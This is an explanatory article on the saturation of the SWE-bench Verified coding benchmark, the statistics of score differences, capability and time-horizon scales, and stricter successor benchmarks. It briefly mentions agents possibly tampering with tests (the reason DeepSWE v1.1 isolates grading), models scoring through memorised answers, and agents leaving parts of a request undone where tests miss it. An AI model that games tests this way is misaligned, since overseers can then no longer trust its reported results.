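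Scores on the repaired set are far higher. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1%, with no internet access except the connection to the model. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on the old set, or about 585 tasks. Even if all 585 were among the 642 that remain, removing bad tasks would raise its score to only 91%, so at least eight points of Fable 5.1's gain must come from better instructions, better grading and a newer model.

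An independent repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from publicly reported faults instead. According to Dan and colleagues, it revised 102 tasks and had models attempt them to test the changes. When it blocked access to the published answers, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

Scale AI's new version covers only the public set. The other 1,134 tasks were built the same way and probably have many of the same faults, but outsiders can't inspect them.

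## When is a benchmark saturated, and what do rising scores still show?

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. Vals AI later archived it as saturated, with the best score at 97.0%. People use "saturated" for at least three different situations, and these are two of them.

A benchmark may be saturated because the top score is almost 100%. It may also be saturated at a lower score if the remaining failures come from faulty tasks, which leave a better agent little to gain, or if the leading systems score so close together that chance could explain their order. In February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was still 19 points below 100%, but OpenAI had found serious faults in 82 tasks, and the best models from four companies were within a point of one another. By September, the top score was also close to 100%.

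*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise scores again. Akhtar and colleagues admit that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice, because researchers rarely have a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

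### How much of a difference could be chance?

Suppose the 500 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. A model that would resolve a share *p* of the pool will score close to *p* on the draw, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks. About 95% of draws give a score within two standard errors of *p*. For 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points at 80% and 0.8 points at 97%, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

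The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because nearly half the tasks come from Django and tasks from one project resemble each other. Running a model many times doesn't remove this uncertainty. Anthropic's 25 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 measure the model's performance on these 500 tasks very precisely, but a different 500 tasks could still have given a score a couple of points higher or lower.

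In Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 97.0% to 96.4%, or 485 tasks to 482. If the models had attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 points, almost twice the lead. Each model would need to attempt about 6,800 tasks for a lead of this size to be statistically significant.

The models attempted the same tasks, though, so they can be compared more precisely. Only tasks that one model resolved and the other failed are evidence about which is better. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and DeepSeek failed 18. If they had 12 failures in common, Opus 5 alone would have failed three tasks and DeepSeek alone six. The standard error of the difference would then be √9 / 500, or 0.6 percentage points. This is smaller than if the models had attempted separate samples of tasks, because a harder sample lowers both scores equally when they share it.

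Even so, a lead of three tasks is too small to show that Opus 5 is better. In the case most favourable to Opus 5, DeepSeek failed the same 15 tasks and three more. If two equally good models differed on three tasks, one model would solve all three a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails. That chance falls below 5% only when the models differ on six or more tasks. Even if a successor to Opus 5 failed no new tasks, it would therefore have to solve at least six of the 15 that Opus 5 failed before a single run could show that it was better.

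### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues built an index of saturation. They divide the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get *R*, then calculate exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when the five models are bunched together and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend alone is not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated. This is partly a result of how the index is calculated, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a larger *R*.

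To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root, which treats SWE-bench Verified as if it had about 22 tasks. Their formula gives these values for SWE-bench Verified, with and without that adjustment:

| | Top five scores | Index, adjusted | Index, using all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, developers' figures | 80.0–80.9% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
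| September 2026, Vals AI | 95.4–97.0% | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The index is higher for February, just before scores rose by 16 points, than for September. Because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling, it can't show whether scores have stopped rising for good or only stalled. It is a good measure of whether a benchmark separates current models but a poor predictor of whether it will separate future ones.

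### Why equal steps give unequal gains

A score is also a misleading ruler for progress over time. Odds are often better. A model that resolves 80% of tasks has odds of 4 to 1, because it passes four for each one it fails. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1. Suppose that each step in ability triples the odds on every task, and that all the tasks are equally hard:

| Steps taken | Odds | Score | Gain in points |
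|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 2 |

On a graph, these scores form an S-shaped curve. Progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although every step is the same size. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which stretches the curve but leaves both ends flat.

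On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of solving a task rose from 1 to 2 in August 2024 (33.2%) to a little over 4 to 1 in November 2025 (80.9%), a factor of about 8.5. By September 2026 they were 32 to 1 (about 97%), another factor of 7.6. Measured this way, the last 16 points represent nearly as much improvement as the 48 before them. That holds only if the last 16 points came from better programming. Also, when scores are this high, a few tasks can change the odds a great deal.

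### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Since each benchmark is informative only along the steep part of its S, one solution is to connect many that are steep in different places. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

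1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the S-curve again, with odds of e^(*a*(*C* − *D*)).

An invented example shows how tests can be joined on one scale. Model A scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a newer one. Model B scores 70% on the newer test and hasn't been run on the old one. On the newer test, A's odds of success are 3 to 7 and B's are 7 to 3, so B's odds are 5.4 times A's. If both tests have the same slope, B's odds on the old test should also be 5.4 times A's 9 to 1, or about 49 to 1, which is a score of 98%. The gap between the models is 40 points on the newer test but would be eight on the old one. B's score on a third test, too hard for A, can then extend the scale upwards.

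Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, described below.

The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can train towards particular tests, and says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. A specialised model can score low even if it is very good in its own field. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are used. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from different benchmarks and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 152.5, while Epoch AI puts it at 155.2.

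### Measuring ability in human working time

METR uses a scale with a more concrete unit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. METR then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits an S-curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

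GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. This is how long the task takes a person, and the model usually works several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, because the odds of success have to rise from even to 4 to 1.

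When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, it also applied the measure to SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' estimates of how long each task takes. The time horizon doubled in under three months on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about seven months on METR's own tasks. The annotators' estimates could explain much of the difference. If the easiest tasks generally take longer than their labels, as METR's timings suggested, the benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than it appears to, and models progress from its easiest tasks to its hardest sooner.

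Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggests another reason. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that the time a task takes a human hardly predicts its difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but predicts it fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold increase. More than 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are estimated to take a human under an hour, so a modest improvement in models could have been enough for them to solve a large share of the benchmark.

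Time horizons can saturate as well. METR noted in February 2026 that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. Its enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with harder tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. When asked to design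 new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

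Converting one scale into another adds further error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used Epoch AI's index to estimate models' 80% time horizons and got figures 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work.

### What did the standstill of late 2025 mean?

OpenAI concluded from the slowdown and its audit that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of progress, and that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

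Some people had already treated the slowdown as evidence about AI progress. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that the *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. But OpenAI's audit later implied an apparent ceiling of 83.6%. If that ceiling had been real, missing the 85% forecast would not have been evidence of slow progress.

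The ceiling on scores could account for the whole slowdown up to November 2025. The odds of success rose by a factor of 5.4 in the nine months to May 2025, but by only 1.6 in the next six months. If 16.4% of the tasks were impossible, the odds should be calculated only over the rest. The factors then become about 10 and 4.5, which both work out to growth of about 28% a month.

The ceiling was not a strict limit, however, because GPT-5.2 had already passed some of the supposedly impossible tasks. Models also could not yet do some of the sound tasks.

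Other measures kept rising while SWE-bench Verified scores stood still. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the two models had nearly identical scores on SWE-bench Verified. The exact figure for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, since METR found in March 2026 that it fell by 40% without the publicly available tasks, which would still leave about seven hours.

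On SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety measured a rise from 51.4% to 56.7% between the same two models, using the same scaffold for both. The rise is about twice the standard error of the difference. Anthropic's figures show a gain of less than two points, so the SWE-Bench Pro results are weaker evidence than the time horizons.

The largest claim of progress not reflected in benchmark scores comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that Anthropic's models have advanced on the capabilities index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The top score on SWE-bench Verified did not change for most of the first six months of that period.

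OpenAI was right that the score had stopped tracking ability, but Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9%, 13 points above Opus 4.6. The benchmark may still have contained sound, difficult tasks that a sufficiently better model could solve, or Mythos Preview may have been trained on more of the answers. A real advance should also raise scores on other tests at about the same time, while exposure to these 500 tasks should mostly raise this one score.

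*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about four weeks after the model's announcement, makes that comparison. For each test, *How good is Mythos?* fits a trend to the best earlier scores and estimates how far ahead of it Mythos Preview was:

| Test | Months ahead of the trend |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), with web search and other tools | 1.6 |
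| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 1.2 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated | 1 to 2 |
| Cybersecurity tests, combined | 0.75 |

This is weaker evidence of exposure than it first appears, because the standstill had flattened the trend on SWE-bench Verified, and any model that ended it would have looked many months ahead. Comparing Mythos Preview's gains over Opus 4.6 on the two benchmarks is fairer. In Anthropic's figures, the score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 53.4% with Opus 4.6 to 77.8% with Mythos Preview, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3.1. The same multiplication would raise Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 92.8%, about a point below Mythos Preview's actual score.

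That calculation assumes that the two benchmarks respond equally to ability, which is only roughly true. SWE-Bench Pro may also have leaked into training data. *How good is Mythos?* gives median values of 42% for SWE-Bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified, read off Anthropic's chart of estimated memorisation. Either models had seen more of SWE-Bench Pro than people believed, or Anthropic's estimates are unreliable.

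The capabilities index is less exposed to both problems. In the analysis, Mythos Preview's estimated score is about 160.4. The estimate rises to 161.5 when SWE-Bench Pro replaces SWE-bench Verified and a few more tests are added, and it would be 0.9 points lower without SWE-Bench Pro. On all of these estimates, Mythos Preview is about as far above Opus 4.6 (155.2) as Opus 4.6 is above GPT-5 (150). On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview is 13 points above Opus 4.6, which is six points above GPT-5. SWE-bench Verified scores seem to have understated progress before February 2026 and then caught up.

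The results by difficulty fit this account but don't prove it. When scores began to rise again in Vals AI's series, from 78.2% for Opus 4.6 to 82.0% for Opus 4.7, the success rate stayed at 90% on tasks rated at under 15 minutes but rose from 43% to 64% on those rated at one to four hours. Better programming skill should help most on hard tasks, but so would remembering the developers' choices, because those tasks also have the strictest tests.

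The jump was therefore probably mostly a real advance and partly the result of remembered answers. Running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on disguised repositories, as Chen and colleagues did with weaker models, would test this directly. If the 13-point gap remained after the renaming, memory of the original code could not be the main cause.

Agreement between tests is also limited evidence of broad progress, because most automatically marked tests measure similar skills. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

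### Using a score in a safety argument

A low score can support the claim that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 500 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks is very probably below 0.6%, because at any higher rate the chance of 500 straight failures is under 5%. This sets an upper limit on its ability, provided the tasks are fair, the scaffold is good and the model is really trying.

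A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. A model that passes all 500 tasks very probably has a true success rate above 99.4% on similar tasks, but its odds of success could be 200 to 1 or 20,000 to 1. It might be able to do a month's work unaided, or it might fail at anything longer than a day. SWE-bench Verified has so few long tasks that it provides almost no evidence either way.

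OpenAI could use o1's score of about 41% as some of its evidence that the model had low autonomy. A score of 95% can't support the same conclusion about a newer model, or show whether that model has reached OpenAI's High level. METR has the same problem with its older tasks. Above 16 hours, they can show that a model is very capable, but not how capable.

Once a benchmark is saturated, evaluators need other evidence, and much of it is inside the companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public.

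## Do high scores carry over to real software work?

High scores carry over only in part. In a 2026 study by METR, project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and judged about half of them not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Newer benchmarks grade more strictly or use tasks that models are unlikely to have seen. The best models of late 2026 score roughly 40% to 75% on them, although slightly older models had already reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified.

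### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest being the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any pull request, without knowing who had written each one. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes. METR counted a patch that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

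Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Many of their objections must have been small, because they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent got an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accepted its patches on 34% of the tasks.

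On this scale, the agents scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The five models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, so the maintainers must have accepted roughly 37% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

A maintainer could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was just poorly written, for example too long or not in the project's style. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, since most of the additional passing patches were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

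The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the agents because the human patches had already been through review, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. However, it did help the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

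The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so one strict reviewer may have raised the average gap.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that many failed patches pass when the tests are loosened, but METR's sample was small and not random.

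The study's main limitation is now its age. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, before the top score rose from 81% to 97%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but that difference cannot be distinguished from noise when only the best models of their time are counted. The difference is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many of Claude Opus 5's patches a maintainer would accept.

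Recruiting maintainers is also slow. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns demands that reviewers made during real code reviews, such as staying compatible with existing code, into a second set of automatic tests. It has 303 tasks from 75 repositories and reports separately whether a patch works and whether it meets the reviewer's demand. Researchers can rerun these tests with little effort, but the tests cover only demands that can be checked automatically.

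### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further by having maintainers write the grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

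Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails any of them. Such a patch scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted total of the criteria the patch meets, so a mergeable patch can score below 100%.

The grader uses hidden tests to check whether the patch works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, and checks that the patch hasn't touched unrelated files. A language model judges readability. Another model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that the tests aren't too narrow.

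Each task's author also tries to pass the task with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference. If the correct solution fails, the criteria are too strict. OpenAI did not require its annotators to write such solutions for SWE-bench Verified.

In one task, the agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is identical, but if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch gets zero.

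That objection to the code is reasonable, but the score is harsh. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the agent could fix the problem in a minute. The chance of failing also grows with the number of blockers. A hypothetical model that meets each of ten blockers 93% of the time would meet all ten only 48% of the time if its failures were independent.

Opus 4.8 had the best scores at launch, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Vals AI had measured it at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

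Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more repositories, and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, the agent should fix both. Cognition ran eight models on the new version and on its predecessor:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
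|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

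The eight models are within 11 points of one another on the older version but spread over 28 points on the newer one, where SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are more than 20 points behind the leaders on FrontierCode 2.0, whereas the leaders on SWE-bench Verified were almost level, with an open model from DeepSeek in second place.

It is hard to say how a good human developer would score. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the code that the projects had merged, and the reference solution differs from the merged code in 80% of the version 2.0 tasks. The benchmark's standard is therefore probably higher than the one the projects applied at the time. METR's maintainers rejected a third of merged human patches under looser rules, so a professional might score well below 100% on this benchmark too.

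Outsiders can't check the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition's own evidence of accuracy is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues claim an 81% lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro in one passage and 81% fewer misclassifications in another. These claims differ, since misclassifications also include correct patches that the grader rejects.

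### DeepSWE's newly written tasks

FrontierCode's tasks are private, but many of the original fixes are public. Datacurve tried to avoid this exposure with DeepSWE, released in May 2026. Its 113 tasks require changes that nobody had made to the projects before. According to Epoch AI, the tasks cover 91 repositories and five programming languages, and a hand-written program grades each task by what the code does.

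Shi (2026) explained in a talk on *DeepSWE* that the benchmark's task writers are often maintainers or major contributors to the projects. Datacurve finds them through a platform where programmers set challenges and compete. The requests average 2,158 characters, about half the length of SWE-Bench Pro's. The reference solutions average 668 lines, while the average fix in SWE-bench Verified changes about 14 lines.

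Shi's team found that Claude models left part of the request undone in roughly two-thirds of the attempts the team examined. For example, a model asked to make a feature work both when a program waits for a result and when it carries on in the meantime might handle only the first case. A test that covers only that case would miss the omission.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) checked whether the publicly available reference solutions passed their own tests. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when run individually. The cause could have been a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in an outside package. The audit took less than an hour and cost under a dollar.

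Two weeks later, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced that it had removed unreliable tests and repaired outdated packages, which may have resolved Kim's four cases. The new version also grades each patch in a separate container so an agent can't tamper with the tests. Most scores moved by only a few points, though Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine.

Even if all four tasks had been impossible, a perfect agent could have scored 96%. The doubts about vague instructions may be more serious, since *TestJack* judged 29 tasks underspecified. Datacurve's low error rate depends on an AI judge, which can be wrong. Shi acknowledged that DeepSWE has too few tasks about finding bugs or reorganising code, both of which take up much of an engineer's time.

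Claude Fable 5 led the first results for version 1.1 with 70%. By November, LLM Reference listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 75.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 in sixth place at 74.3%. The models' developers ran these later tests themselves, and Kimi's developer did not use the standard scaffold. The reference solutions have now been public for months, so newer models could have trained on them.

### Short requests and private company code

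Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench uses requests that read like messages between colleagues. Snorkel shortened the long Open Library task from SWE-Bench Pro to 639 characters and named no functions or files in it. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 12 open-source repositories, and Snorkel keeps half of the tasks private. For bug reports, Snorkel chose cases in which the original developers had to run the program and study its behaviour to find the cause.

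Fixed tests would reject many good solutions to such short requests. Snorkel AI therefore has an AI agent write tests suited to each submitted patch, following an expert's instructions. A patch that works is a "basic solve". To count as a "tasteful solve", it must also follow the project's practices, avoid unnecessary code and pass a quality review by AI judges.

In Snorkel AI's latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% for basic solves and 39.3% for tasteful ones, while GPT-6 Astra scored 60% and 36.8%.

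Models with the same score can solve different tasks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports an earlier tie in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had tasteful solves on 33 of 95 tasks. Only 13 of these tasks were the same for all three, and at least one model succeeded on 55. Some of this difference is luck, but someone choosing a model for a particular kind of work would learn little from the tie.

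The quality grades are also unstable. GPT-5.5 had a tasteful solve rate of 16.0% at launch and 29.5% six weeks later, at the same effort setting. In between, Snorkel AI replaced its single AI judge with a panel of two, added more trials and changed which tasks counted. Ehrenberg says the panel lowered scores by around 4% on average, which makes GPT-5.5's jump harder to explain.

Real-SWE comes closest to ordinary commercial work because its code belongs to real companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) says the firm licensed private code from businesses whose products have substantial usage, including an events app with more than 200,000 users. In one task, a billing service issues invoices without tax. The agent must handle businesses that set their own rate, businesses that use an outside tax service and customers who are exempt, then report each settled sale to the tax authority.

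Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on Real-SWE at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, which makes it closer to a set of case studies. Specific Labs ran each model eight times per task, so the lead amounts to four runs out of 80. If a model tends to solve a task either every time or never, the repeated runs add almost no information, and the margin of error on each score is about 30 points either way.

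### What accounts for the lower scores?

These benchmarks have harder tasks and stricter grading than SWE-bench Verified, and models are less likely to have seen the answers. Results for the same models help to separate the effects of these differences. The Senior SWE-Bench figures below come from Ehrenberg (2026), *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, and Fable 5's FrontierCode score is from Agentpedia.

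| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | 95.0% | 88.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic solves | 46.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful solves | 29.1% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks | 29.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |

Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 in every row. GPT-5.5 ranks last on SWE-bench Verified, first for basic solves, and last again when code quality is counted. Its later score of 29.5% suggests that the judging caused part of its fall on Senior SWE-Bench, but FrontierCode results also suggest a weakness in code quality, and METR had found a similar weakness in GPT-5. A team that reviews all its code might therefore rank these models differently from one that only needs a working prototype.

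Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In the July update of Senior SWE-Bench, it scored 62.1% for basic solves and 34.7% for tasteful ones. As a rough breakdown, the 35-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to basic solves comes from different tasks and tests, while the further 27-point drop to tasteful solves comes from judging quality on the same tasks and is similar to the gap that METR found.

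Larger code changes can't account for most of those 35 points. Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, many of which need far more code than those in SWE-bench Verified. The Pro tasks also come with long lists of requirements, and their answers are public. Models seem to lose more points when they must work out what someone wants, or when they can't rely on memory, than when they have to write more code. Fable 5 scored 25 points lower on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSWE's tasks are much longer, so memory probably explains only part of the difference.

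Task selection also lowers some scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a set of 100 newly written tasks from 87 projects, chosen because they were hard for current models. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Opus 5.5 still scored 67.3%, although partial credit raised its score. Scores on tasks picked for difficulty are weak evidence of what share of everyday work a model can do.

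The companies behind these benchmarks often have a commercial interest in the results. Datacurve supplies training data, so it benefits from showing where models are weak. Cognition runs Claude models in Devin. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's creators, praises Fable 5 in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) as the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. These interests are a reason to want independent checks, but the results from different makers partly agree. Opus 5.5 ranks first and GPT-6 Astra second on FrontierCode 2.0, Senior SWE-Bench and ExpertCrowd-SWE.

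### Did higher scores mean more useful agents?

There is good evidence that much of the rise from 33% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified reflects real improvement, although a score of 97% doesn't mean that an agent can handle 97% of an engineer's work. Models that were far apart on the benchmark usually rank in the same order elsewhere. The maintainers in METR's study also accepted more patches from newer models, though acceptance rose more slowly than the test scores.

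High scores also carry over to some new practical tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), and Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Fable 5.1's median run took 5.4 minutes, so most of the tasks are probably limited in scope, like those in SWE-bench Verified.

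Epoch AI studied 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each one without AI. In a small but growing fraction of cases, one contributor's merged work from a single day was estimated to need more than 24 hours. The estimates could be off, and people building a coding agent are unusually skilled at using one, but this code was accepted into a real project, which is stronger evidence of useful work than passing a test.

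METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when the best models resolved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainer study makes that result a little less surprising, since a patch that passes the tests but needs rewriting can take more time than it saves.

Gains from training on a benchmark's own tasks may not carry over at all. Evtikhiev, describing research at the software company JetBrains, reports that models improved dramatically on the exact tasks used to train them, but often did no better on other benchmarks or even on slightly different tasks in the same code. A developer that trained heavily on SWE-bench could therefore raise its model's score without making the model much more useful. Scores on different benchmarks broadly agree, so such training is unlikely to explain all of the leading models' improvement, but it may explain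 why some models do so much worse on new tasks.

### Audit trails and private tasks

Many people who rely on coding scores never learn how a benchmark was built. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it. His proposal, made in November 2026 and accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would accompany the score and state:

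- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the makers did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but it didn't describe the tasks or test other companies' models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promotes its models with results from its own benchmark, CursorBench.

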